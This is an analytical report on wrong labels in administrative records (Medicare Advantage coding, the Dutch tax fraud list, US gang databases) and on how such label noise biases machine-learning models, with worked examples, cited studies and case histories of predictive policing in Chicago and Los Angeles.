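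The two sides may be closer than the memo suggests. MedPAC's report came out the same day and put the excess at about 4 percent after the standard cut. Buck doesn't say whether the CMS figure also accounts for that cut. If it does, the two estimates differ by about two percentage points, and the insurers' preferred figure would still mean an excess of roughly $8 billion to $11 billion a year. Insurers benefit from a low estimate, but that is no reason to dismiss this one, because it comes from CMS, the agency that pays them.

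CMS does not check acute stroke codes from doctors' visits against hospital codes before paying for them. HHS OIG recommended that CMS stop paying for these codes when no hospital code exists for the same year. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, but pointed to its audits and a new payment model. In that model, 91 of the 95 stroke codes still count toward payment.

CMS plans to audit more insurers and to extrapolate from the results, according to MedPAC's *Report to the Congress* (2026). Extrapolation could change insurers' behaviour more than extra audits would, because an insurer would repay in proportion to its error rate rather than only for the wrong codes that auditors happen to sample. In November 2026, CMS proposed audit changes that it estimates could recover about $9 billion for each payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes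 to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026).

### The Dutch fraud list

The Dutch tax authority kept a list called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility, from 2013 until early 2020. Staff used it to record signs that a person might have committed fraud, and an entry could start from an unconfirmed suspicion.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated the list in 2021 and fined the tax authority €3.7 million in 2022. It found that the list had no legal basis, that some of the information was wrong or out of date, and that staff had kept the information for too long. About 270,000 people were on the list. Some were wrongly recorded as fraudsters, and a person could be denied a payment arrangement for tax debts because they were listed.

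The 270,000 figure covers everyone on the list, presumably including some people who had committed fraud, so it is not a count of mistakes. As with New York's gang database, the list's size and weak removal process give good reason to expect many stale and false labels, but they are not enough to determine what share of the labels are wrong.

The regulator also found that staff had been told to judge fraud risk partly by nationality and appearance. Innocent people with certain backgrounds were therefore more likely to end up on the list, which is feature-dependent label noise. The instructions caused this unequal error, whereas in a gang database it can arise simply because police stop some people more often.

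These errors could accumulate at the tax authority without bonuses or quotas. As with old gang entries, keeping a name on the list was probably safer for staff than removing it.

### What the cases have in common

| Label | Who gains from a wrong value | Direction of error | Measured size | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang member (California, Chicago, New York) | Officers whose superiors count gang contacts; agencies that fear missing someone | Mostly too many labels | 23% of sampled CalGang criteria lacked support | Independent checks and dependable removal |
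| Crime category (Washington) | Commanders judged by crime figures | Allegedly too few serious labels | No reliable rate | Independent review; control over edits |
| Diagnosis (Medicare Advantage) | Insurers | Mostly too many labels | $21.43 billion overpaid and $2.23 billion underpaid in 2023 | A check before payment |
| Possible fraudster (Netherlands) | No one directly; staff avoid blame by keeping entries | Too many labels | About 270,000 people listed; share wrong unknown | Correction and timely removal |

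In every case, the people who kept the labels faced few consequences when a label was wrong in a way that suited them. Nobody without a stake in the result reliably checked the labels, either. Washington had an independent check until 2013, and Medicare has one only after it has paid.

Staleness is less universal because it affects only labels that describe a person's present condition, such as "gang member", "acute stroke" or "possible fraudster". A crime category describes a past event, so it does not go out of date, though it can be wrong from the start or become wrong through a later edit.

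Institutions can produce wrong labels without numerical targets or deliberate lies. Commanders in Washington had to worry about crime figures, but the Dutch staff had no known target. Florida's fake diagnosis codes were an alleged fraud, while doctors in traditional Medicare recorded the same wrong stroke code with almost nothing to gain. An analyst who looks only for a corrupt motive will miss errors that begin as carelessness and persist because the people who could correct them gain nothing by doing so.

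The direction of error also varies between cases. It seems to depend on which mistakes would harm the institution, though this is unproven. Officials investigated these records because someone had already complained or noticed a pattern, so the cases can't show how often institutions with similar incentives keep accurate labels. The evidence from Washington is also the weakest on the question most useful to settle, because the inspectors documented the failed controls but did not measure the errors.

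## What wrong labels do to a trained model

A model trained on gang database entries learns to predict whether police have listed a person, which can differ from whether the person belongs to a gang. The model can still rank people correctly if labelling errors affect everyone at the same rates. But if police wrongly list more non-members in some neighbourhoods than in others, the model learns to use living there as a sign of gang membership. This raises its score on a standard test, because the test labels come from the same database.

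### The probability a model learns

Let *x* stand for everything the model receives about a person, such as age, neighbourhood and number of police stops. Three quantities determine what it learns:

- η(*x*), the true probability, is the share of people with features *x* who belong to a gang.
- α(*x*), the false-label rate, is the share of non-members with features *x* whom police record as members.
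- β(*x*), the miss rate, is the share of members with features *x* whom police have not recorded.

There are two ways to get a recorded label of 1. The person is a member and police have listed him, which has probability (1 − β(*x*))η(*x*), or he is not a member and police have listed him anyway, which has probability α(*x*)(1 − η(*x*)). The probability of being listed is the sum:

*r*(*x*) = (1 − β(*x*))η(*x*) + α(*x*)(1 − η(*x*)).

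Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan proved this equation in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) and used it to work out when a model trained on wrong labels still gives useful answers. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the trained model's output approaches *r*(*x*), not η(*x*).

If the model is supposed to identify current gang members, α includes entries that were false from the start and entries that have gone out of date. In a sample of CalGang criteria, 23 percent lacked support, but that figure is not an estimate of α, because an unsupported entry may still be correct.

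### When the order of risk survives

Suppose first that α and β are the same for everyone. The equation then becomes a straight line:

*r*(*x*) = α + (1 − α − β)η(*x*).

As long as α and β add up to less than one, the line slopes upward, so a person with a higher true probability is also more likely to be listed. The table assumes a false-label rate of 2 percent and a miss rate of 10 percent.

| True probability of membership | Probability the model learns |
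|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 19.6% |
| 60% | 54.8% |

The model ranks everyone in the correct order, but its probabilities are wrong. It estimates almost 3 percent for a person whose true probability is 1 percent, and its estimates are too low for anyone whose true probability is above about 17 percent. This matters little to a police department that only wants a list of the 100 people at highest risk, but a department that acts on everyone above a fixed probability would have to know the labels' error rates to choose the right cut-off.

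One of the two error rates can exceed a half if their total stays below one, according to *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), an overview of the theory. If both rates are constant, a database that misses 70 percent of gang members still preserves the order as long as it wrongly lists fewer than 30 percent of non-members. If the rates add up to exactly one, members and non-members are equally likely to be listed, so the label contains no information. If they add up to more than one, the order reverses.

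When the rates vary, the condition has to hold for every kind of person. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) explains that the recorded label must stay informative at each *x*, and that agreeing with the true label on average isn't enough. Gang databases fail this condition for people police have never met. Police have listed none of them, whether or not they are gang members, so α is zero and β is one. A model would give all of them a risk near zero, including the gang members.

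### How uneven errors break the order

Suppose two districts each have 10,000 residents, 5 percent of whom belong to gangs. In both districts, police fail to list 10 percent of gang members. The only difference is that police wrongly list 1 percent of non-members in District A and 8 percent in District B.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Gang members | 500 | 500 |
| Members listed | 450 | 450 |
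| Non-members listed | 95 | 760 |
| Total listed | 545 | 1,210 |
| Share of residents listed | 5.45% | 12.1% |
| Share of entries that are false | 17% | 63% |

A model whose inputs include where people live will predict more than twice the risk in District B, although the districts do not differ. These numbers are invented because no one has measured the false-label rate in any real district.

The model will also rank some people in the wrong order. A resident of District A whose other characteristics give him a true probability of 12 percent gets a score of 11.7 percent, which is lower than the average score in District B, where the true probability is 5 percent. A resident of District B with no chance of being in a gang gets 8 percent, which is higher than the score of a District A resident whose true probability is 7 percent.

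The number of stops can have the same effect. With the detection rates assumed earlier for repeated stops, people with the same 5 percent chance of membership would score about 4 percent after three stops and 30 percent after ten.

Menon and colleagues proved that uneven errors leave the order intact if, roughly speaking, errors are most common in the cases that are hardest to call and the two error rates differ only in a restricted way. This is a sensible description of someone sorting handwritten digits, who will confuse the badly written ones, but a poor description of a gang database, because two people who are equally unlikely to be gang members may live on streets that police patrol very differently.

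### Experiments with errors in one group

Researchers have tested the effect of wrong labels by taking data with labels they assume are right, changing some of the labels in one group, and training a model on the result. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, did this with data on income, crime, credit, employment and medical images. They changed a share of a disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable ones and left the test data unchanged. They then measured how much more often the model recognised favourable cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one.

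The models didn't receive the group as an input, but other features often predicted it. The table shows how accurately, measured by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random case from one category above a random case from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Data | Correct label changed in training | How well other features reveal the group (AUC) | Gap, no labels changed | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
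|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Women with high incomes recorded as low | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Crime | Low violent crime rate recorded as high | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| NIH (chest X-rays) | Women with disease recorded as healthy | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Compas (reoffending) | Black defendants who did not reoffend recorded as reoffending | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
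| Folktables (employment) | Employed people recorded as unemployed | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The gap between the two groups grew most where group membership was easy to predict from the features. It barely changed in the Compas data because the groups were hard to distinguish there, so training on the wrong labels also lowered the model's accuracy on favourable cases for the advantaged group.

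*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a similar experiment with medical images, in which the researchers recorded 25 percent of the sick patients in one group as healthy. When a model couldn't tell the groups apart, its accuracy on the mislabeled group mostly recovered, because it learned the right pattern from everyone else. Its accuracy on that group fell further the more easily it could tell the groups apart.

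A gang model would probably behave more like the Adult model than the Compas one. Neighbourhood and number of stops are obvious columns to include, and the false-label rate probably depends on them. The model wouldn't have to infer who is over-policed, because that information would already be in its input data.

### Why more data does not help

More data reduces random error. With 100 people in each district, police would list about five in District A and 12 in District B, and an analyst might put the difference down to chance. With 10,000 in each, the counts are 545 and 1,210, which chance can't plausibly explain, so the analyst becomes more confident in a difference in gang membership that doesn't exist.

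Errors that depend on a person's features don't cancel out, because they repeatedly affect the same people. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) generated errors in the same dataset ten times. The errors fell on different cases each time when the error rate depended only on a case's category, but the same cases were repeatedly mislabeled when it depended on the case's features. An analyst who adds another year of gang records will mostly get more of the same mistakes.

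*Label Noise* (2024) also proves a mathematical limit on learning from wrong labels. Suppose there are two categories, and the noise overwhelms the signal in a share ε of all cases. Without further assumptions, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee an error rate less than ε/2 above the best possible one. If police records are uninformative about 10 percent of a city's residents, up to five percentage points of extra error may remain, however many of those records the model is trained on.

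Adding records from the affected group may not help when some of their labels are wrong, and it could even widen the gap. Ceccon and colleagues compared models trained with and without the disadvantaged group. When 20 percent of the group's favourable labels were wrong, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, though most of those differences were within the margin of error.

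### Why the test set misses the error

Analysts usually test a trained model on part of their data that they set aside before training. This shows whether the model has memorised its training examples, but it can't detect wrong labels, because the test labels come from the same police records.

In the two-district example, a model that uses only the district has an AUC of 0.60 on the recorded labels, while a correct model that gives everyone 5 percent has an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. On the true labels, both would have an AUC of 0.50. An analyst who chooses between them using police data will pick the district model, which has learned where police make mistakes.

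The same problem makes it hard to tell whether cleaning the labels has worked. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes an attempt to predict which apps Google would remove from its store. Removing suspected mislabeled apps from the training data did not improve the model. When the researchers removed the largest suspect group, about a third of the dataset, the AUC fell by 0.023. One explanation is that the test set still contained the errors, so a better model scored worse on it. But the researchers had also discarded many useful examples, and their results can't separate the two effects.

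Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, could separate them because they had introduced the errors themselves. They trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in about 192,000 mammograms from three makes of scanner. For one make at a time, they took 30 percent of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories and relabelled their images as not dense. They then chose each model's cut-off using a validation set (a separate sample for adjusting a model after training), once with correct labels and once with labels containing the same kind of error. The table gives the share of truly dense images from the affected make of scanner that the model recognised.

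| Scanner with wrong labels | Share of images | No wrong labels | Wrong in training only | Wrong in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 89% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| GE | 8% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Fujifilm | 3% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |

For Hologic images, wrong validation labels caused most of the harm to the model's performance. The researchers had set the cut-off so that 10 percent of the images labeled "not dense" would be false alarms. Many dense images now had that label, so each one the model correctly recognised counted as a false alarm. Keeping the measured rate at 10 percent required a higher cut-off, which made the model miss almost half of the dense images. Its real false-alarm rate on Hologic images was only 1.2 percent.

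In a gang database, the same mechanism would have the opposite effect. When a model flags a non-member whom police have wrongly listed, the test counts the flag as correct. The measured false-alarm rate is then too low, and an analyst aiming for 10 percent would set a cut-off that flags more non-members than intended.

Correct validation labels nearly solved the problem for Hologic scanners but helped much less for the two smaller groups. The models had learned a separate, wrong pattern for those scanners, and a single cut-off for all groups couldn't correct it. If false gang labels are concentrated in a few small neighbourhoods, testing on better labels would reveal the error but not fix the model.

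### Relearning the inclusion criteria

A model can do even better on the test set if its inputs include the facts police used to make the entries. Suppose the table has columns for tattoos, clothing, companions and locations, and police listed everyone who met two criteria. The model can learn this rule from the examples and apply it to new people almost perfectly.

In the earlier example with two independent criteria, a model that had learned the rule would agree with the database every time, but only 46 percent of the people it flagged would be gang members. It would also miss the 42 of 50 members who didn't meet both criteria. Very high accuracy on gang labels should therefore make an analyst suspicious, because membership is hard to observe and the rule is easy for a model to learn.

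No one appears to have directly tested what wrong labels do to a model trained on gang records. The closest experiment comes from university admissions. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores as correct. They then biased these scores, which ran from 4 to 20, by adding points for men and subtracting points for women, up to 2.5 points on average.

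The researchers trained one model on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a document's content. Another used 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. A third used both. The two models with embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately, but the model with only the 396 measures predicted the original scores best. With the largest bias, the embeddings-only model would have admitted almost no women if the university had taken the top 20 percent.

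The researchers had left gender out of the data, but it could still be predicted from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.996. After they removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, the AUC was still 0.81. Deleting a neighbourhood column from gang data may likewise fail to hide the neighbourhood if the data still record where police stopped someone and with whom.

Restricting the inputs worked well here partly because the officers' original scores depended almost entirely on what the 396 measures captured. Police have no equally good list of measures. The obvious candidates are the inclusion criteria, and a model restricted to those would learn the rule that produced the wrong labels.

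### When the entry is an input

The errors are somewhat less harmful if the model uses gang entries as one input to predict something police record accurately, such as who gets shot. The model can then learn how well an entry predicts that outcome. Suppose that in the two districts, gang members have a 5 percent chance of being shot in a given year and everyone else has a 0.5 percent chance. Among listed people, the risk is 4.2 percent in District A but only 2.2 percent in District B, because more of the entries there are false. A model that knows the district can give less weight to entries from District B.

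But the model can only discount the labels on average. It scores the 760 non-members on District B's list at more than four times their actual risk, and the 450 members at less than half of theirs. The discount may also disappear if the model predicts arrests instead of shootings, since people whom police watch closely are more likely both to be listed and to be arrested.

### Lessons from arrest data

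Researchers had already found the same problem in tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. No one can observe every crime, so developers train these tools on arrests. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reports that even for violent crimes, where arrests seemed the safest measure to use, the likelihood of arrest varies with features of the offence, including the offender's race. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law paper, concludes that arrest is a biased and therefore flawed measure of reoffending.

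Training a model on a different administrative record may only change the pattern of errors. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) describes a study of Bogotá that replaced arrests with crimes reported by victims. The predictions were still biased, because victims in some districts report fewer of the crimes they suffer. It also describes a 2016 simulation of drug crime in Oakland, in which predictions sent police to minority and low-income neighbourhoods. If police respond to a gang model's predictions by making more stops in a district, they will probably list more non-members there as gang members, and the next model will learn from those entries.

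Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, asked whether a model that predicts arrests should include where people live. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because fewer crimes lead to the same number of arrests there. That person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but can make its predictions of crime worse.

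One study compared two models on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. It used real data on later arrests but simulated later crimes, because no one knows how many there were. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used neighbourhood. The model with neighbourhood predicted the simulated crimes better if the study assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were sufficiently more likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record. If it assumed they were less likely to reoffend, the simpler model predicted better.

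Their second case needed no such assumption, because the health data recorded both patients' actual illness and their medical costs. They trained two models to predict costs, one with 128 inputs and one that added past costs and demographic details, for a total of 150. The model with fewer inputs identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. This makes it harder to dismiss the problem as a product of the simulation, although the data were a synthetic copy released to protect patients' privacy.

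Dropping neighbourhood from the two-district model would give everyone a score of about 8.8 percent, which is still too high, but it would remove the false difference between the districts. In a real city the choice is less clear, because many gangs are based in particular places, so neighbourhood may be useful evidence of membership. The right decision depends on how much true membership varies between districts, which can't be measured from the police records.

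### What the recorded data cannot settle

The data provide one number, *r*(*x*), for each kind of person, but the equation has three unknowns, so many combinations of values fit equally well. All five rows in this table produce recorded rates of 5.45 percent in District A and 12.1 percent in District B.

| Explanation | True membership, A and B | False-label rate, A and B | Miss rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
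| Police wrongly list more people in B | 5% and 5% | 1% and 8% | 10% and 10% |
| B has more gang members | 5% and 12.5% | 1% and 1% | 10% and 10% |
| Police miss more members in A | 12.5% and 12.5% | 1% and 1% | 63% and 10% |
| Police never list a non-member | 6.1% and 13.4% | 0% and 0% | 10% and 10% |
| B has no gang members at all | 5% and 0% | 1% and 12.1% | 10% in A |

The last row is absurd for most cities, but an analyst needs knowledge from outside the data to reject it. The first three rows are all plausible, and they have conflicting implications for policy. The first suggests that police should correct their records in District B, while the third suggests that they are neglecting District A.

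*Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) gives the more general result that an analyst can't generally recover error rates that vary from case to case without making additional assumptions. Even when error rates are constant, different pairs of error rates and true probabilities can fit the same noisy data, as *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes. That paper resolves the ambiguity by assuming that some cases are clear examples of each category. If an analyst knew of people in District B who were certainly not in a gang, the share of them on the list would estimate α. But the analyst would need such people in every district and at every level of police attention.

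Several independent labels for the same person would also help. According to *InstanT* (2023), three informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates for a particular case. Three officers could each judge whether someone is a gang member, but all three may be relying on the same earlier entry, and officers who have never met the person have no informative label to give.

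Analysts can still calculate how much their conclusions depend on the assumptions. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. In data from Florida, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and some critics attributed this to the higher rearrest rate among Black defendants. The paper examines what would follow if the two groups reoffended equally often and 12 percent of white defendants had committed new crimes without being arrested.

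The answer depended on whether COMPAS had given those hidden offenders high or low scores, which the researchers could not tell from the data. Under most of the possibilities, the groups' error rates differed even more than the measured rates did. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that police never arrest an innocent person. False entries are the main problem in gang records, so an analyst of those records can't make the equivalent assumption, and the range of possible answers would be wider.

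The evidence on stops and inclusion criteria casts the most doubt on the assumption that error rates are the same for everyone, which is also the assumption that would simplify the problem most. To avoid relying on it, an analyst needs a reference sample of people from both districts, on and off the list, whose gang membership independent reviewers have judged on better evidence.

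## How gang labels have reached prediction systems

Gang labels have reached prediction systems in four ways. A model can use the label as an input or learn to predict it. Police can use the label to choose whom to score and watch, or write it into reports that a model later processes. Official reviews and research papers document a case of each from the 2010s, and none describes anyone checking the labels before they were used.

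### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012, Chicago police began using risk models to predict who would be a victim or offender in a shooting within 18 months. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built five versions of the first model, the Strategic Subject List. They then built its successor, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, which police launched in January 2019.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs to the last two models, Version 5 of the Strategic Subject List and its successor. Both used a person's age at the latest arrest, past shootings and assaults in which the person was the victim, arrests for violence and weapons, and the trend in the person's involvement in crime. Version 5 also used drug arrests and gang affiliation, which the successor dropped.

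*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) reports that the mayor's office said the model no longer used gang affiliation, while the police confirmed that it did. The inspector general's list supports the police account, because Version 5 scores remained in use until January 2019.

The advisory does not give the weight of each input, so we can't tell how much a wrong gang label changed a score. According to a press analysis reposted by the AI Incident Database, being the victim of a shooting or an assault predicted gun violence far better than an arrest for weapons possession did. The lead researcher said that the model did not use race, gender or geography. Gang affiliation may have indirectly given the model some geographic information, since many gangs are based on particular streets.

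Police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person's score could reflect an old gang label for almost two and a half years, even if he had since left the gang. The label may already have been old in August 2016, because Chicago had no regular process for removing gang designations.

Everyone Chicago police had arrested in the four years before the calculation received a score, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. Gunshot victims with no arrests were not scored. Richardson and colleagues cite an analysis that found more than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been a victim of crime, which conflicts with the inspector general's account. The published data count only arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, so people arrested for other offences probably appeared to have no arrests.

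Police had recorded 64,947 of the people with Version 5 scores, or 16 percent, as confirmed gang members. But one district commander estimated that about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were. To these officers, a score meant the same as a gang label, so the model in effect labeled more than 300,000 people whom police had never confirmed as gang members.

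Police used the scores to help choose people for "custom notifications", visits that combined a warning with an offer of social services. Richardson and colleagues report that the department's order encouraged police to seek the "highest possible charges" against anyone they visited and later arrested. Commanders could also use a score as one of ten criteria for a programme of tougher prosecution aimed at violent, gang-related crime.

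Police ended the risk models on 1 November 2019. Neither the department nor RAND, the research organisation it had hired as an evaluator, evaluated Versions 2 to 5, so there is no performance figure for the version known to have used gang labels.

### A neural network that predicts the gang label

*Partially Generative Neural Networks for Gang Crime Classification with Partial Information* (Seo, Chan and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained to predict whether police would classify a violent crime as gang-related. The data covered 68,065 homicides, robberies and aggravated assaults in Los Angeles from 2014 to 2016. Officers in the LAPD's gang division had flagged 10,860 of them, or 16 percent, as gang-related.

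This label describes a crime instead of a person, but it can contain the same errors. Police flag a crime if there is any evidence that the suspect or victim is a gang member, or if the crime is consistent with gang activity. An officer who finds a false gang entry for a robbery suspect therefore has grounds to flag the robbery. The researchers chose serious crimes because they expected police to flag them more consistently, but they did not check any flags against independent evidence.

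The model had five inputs: the type of premises, the main weapon, the number of suspects, the gang territory where the crime took place, and the officer's written narrative. The territories came from a 2009 map. To turn a narrative into numbers, the researchers represented each word as a list of 300 numbers and averaged the lists.

Narratives take time to write, so the researchers also wanted predictions for crimes that did not have a narrative yet. During training, part of the network learned to estimate the narrative's 300 numbers from the other four inputs. When a new crime had no narrative, the network used this estimate. The table compares the network's AUC with that of logistic regression, a simpler standard method.

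| Year | Network, with narrative | Network, without | Logistic regression, with narrative | Logistic regression, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 2015 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 2016 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The narratives may help the model partly because officers state in them that suspects are gang members. In the one example Seo and colleagues print, the officer describes an attack with a bat and ends by noting that the arrested suspects belong to a gang, whose name the researchers blanked out. A model given this narrative doesn't have to infer anything from the circumstances of the crime. Seo and colleagues don't report how many narratives mention gang membership, so the size of this effect is unknown.

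The territory input has a similar problem. Police treat a crime's location in gang territory as evidence that the crime is gang-related, so the model can score well just by learning that rule.

The test set also contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged crimes, which makes the model look more useful than it would be in practice. If it correctly labeled 85 percent of flagged crimes and wrongly labeled 15 percent of unflagged crimes as flagged, then 85 percent of the crimes it labeled as flagged in the balanced test would have the flag. In the full data, where only 16 percent of crimes are flagged, that share would fall to 52 percent.

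The paper describes an experiment and doesn't report any use of the network by police.

### Operation LASER's points

Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) used gang labels to help choose people for police attention. The LAPD started it in one area of the city in 2011 and eventually extended it to 16 of the city's 21 areas. One part of the program directed patrols to places with a lot of gun crime. The other part, the Chronic Offender Program, gave people points.

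| Ground | Points at the start | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any past arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident involving a gun in the last two years |
| Violence | 5 for any violent crime on record | 5 for each arrest for a violent crime in the last two years |
| "Quality police contact" in the last two years | 1 each | 1 each |

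Analysts in each area were supposed to list the 12 people with the most points. They could then produce a bulletin for patrol officers on each person, including a photograph, address, gang affiliation and recent police contacts. The area's commander assigned officers to follow up, for example by sending the person a letter or checking that he was obeying the terms of his parole.

The programme gave people five points for a gang label, the same as for an arrest for a violent crime. Its documents didn't define who counted as a gang member or explain how to treat arrests that prosecutors had rejected, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). A person could therefore get five points for an unsupported gang label.

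Many areas did not follow the formula. The inspector general's staff visited eight areas and found that five selected people based on informal referrals from officers. Three of those five still calculated points so that they could enter the people in the database. Two of the eight areas did not use points. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points.

About 59 percent had 25 points or fewer, so a gang label would have supplied at least a fifth of the points for anyone in that group who was labeled. The review doesn't include how many people received gang points or how many reached a list because of them.

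Early evaluations of LASER were favourable. In Newton, where it began, homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix* summarises a study that found significant reductions in gun crime in districts that received both parts of the programme. But that study can't separate the effect of targeting people from that of extra patrols. Neither result shows whether the people with gang points were in gangs.

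The LAPD suspended the Chronic Offender Program in August 2018 and cancelled it in April 2019. Chief Michel Moore told the police commission that the department would not use programmes that failed to produce results, according to Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program*.

### How points, stops and cards can feed one another

The sociologist Sarah Brayne spent two and a half years studying the LAPD for *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), including a division in South Los Angeles that used LASER. She argues that its points created a feedback loop, in which police contacts were both a cause and a result of a high score. Together with the rules for gang entries, her account suggests the following sequence:

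1. An analyst gives someone enough points to put him on the list.
2. Officers who recognise him from a bulletin look for a lawful reason to stop him, or ask if he will talk to them.
3. They fill out a field interview card, which has space for his gang affiliation and his companions.
4. The card adds a point to his score.
5. The card may also supply a criterion for a gang entry, such as being seen with listed members.
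6. If analysts then count him as a gang member, he gets another five points.

Officers described the first four steps to Brayne. One explained that police might stop a man for jaywalking one day and for not using his turn signal the next, and added, "So that's two points." The last two steps are an inference. The LAPD was still making CalGang entries from field interview cards in those years, but no one has traced a real person through the whole loop.

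Officers may also have had an incentive to keep the loop going. One told Brayne that points gave officers a reason to fill out a card on the same person every day instead of every two weeks. Supervisors in the Metropolitan Division also counted the cards officers filled out.

The strength of the loop depends on what counted as a "quality police contact." The officer who spoke to Brayne said that every contact added a point. Department staff told the inspector general's office that only cards describing an incident with a gun counted, but no document defined the term. If the staff were right, a jaywalking stop would normally have added nothing. Some analysts seem to have used the looser meaning, because several people in the database had between 20 and 45 points for contacts. Police would be very unlikely to connect one person with a gun 45 times in two years without that person going to prison.

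A simple model shows how much the loop could magnify a wrong label. Let *B* be a man's points from everything except police contacts. Suppose officers stop him *s* times a month, plus *c* extra times for each point he has, and every stop earns a point for two years. His total, *P*, then settles where

*P* = *B* + 24(*s* + *cP*), so *P* = (*B* + 24*s*)/(1 − 24*c*).

If each point leads to one extra stop every 50 months, *c* is 0.02 and the denominator is 0.52. A false gang label adds five points to *B* but eventually raises his total by 9.6. If each point leads to one extra stop every 24 months, his total keeps growing until officers have no more time to stop him. If only contacts involving guns count, *c* is close to zero and the label adds about five points to his total.

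Officers seem to have had little contact with most people on the lists. Almost 30 percent of the people in the database had no updates, and another 18 percent had just one. When officers tried to find someone for a parole or probation check or a similar visit, they failed about 70 percent of the time. Even among the 14 people with the most updates, the inspector general's staff could attribute only 12 face-to-face contacts to LASER. But the staff couldn't tell what had prompted about half of all the updates, so there may have been more of these contacts.

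Chicago offers better evidence that scoring people can lead to more contact cards. RAND compared people on the first version of the Strategic Subject List with similar people who were not on it. Richardson and colleagues report that those on the list were 50 percent more likely to have at least one contact card in the following year. RAND did not find that the list reduced gun violence. It also didn't examine whether the extra cards led to gang labels, so the study supports only one step of the loop, from scoring to cards.

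### The formal result on feedback

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved that a loop of this kind can send every patrol to one neighbourhood even if that neighbourhood has only slightly more crime than another. In the paper's model, one officer covers two regions. An urn holds a ball for each past crime record, red for Region A and black for Region B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the region that matches its colour. If he discovers a crime there, he adds another ball of that colour.

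Suppose the officer has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime on a day in Region A and an 11 percent chance in Region B. If half the balls in the urn are black, 52.4 percent of new balls will be black on average. If 80 percent are black, 81.5 percent of new balls will be. Black balls always make up a larger share of the new balls than of those already in the urn, so Region B's share keeps rising. In the long run the officer goes only to Region B, although its crime rate justifies just 52.4 percent of his time.

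If the two regions have equal crime rates, the split of the officer's time between them settles at a random value that depends partly on the starting records. He never learns that the rates are equal, because he collects too little information about the region he visits less.

Ensign and colleagues also ran a simulation using estimates of drug use in Oakland. It sent all the police to the busier of two areas, although that area should have received only 56.7 percent of them. The result was the same when old records gradually disappeared from the urn, which suggests that routinely purging records would not stop a feedback loop by itself.

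The main objection is that police learn about many crimes from victims, who can call from anywhere. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to a second version of their model and find that the reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. The table applies their formula to the same two regions, assuming that residents report crime at its true rate.

| Weight given to crimes that officers discover | Share of patrols sent to Region B |
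|---|---|
| 0% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 90% | 62.4% |
| 99% | 91.0% |
| 100% | 100% |

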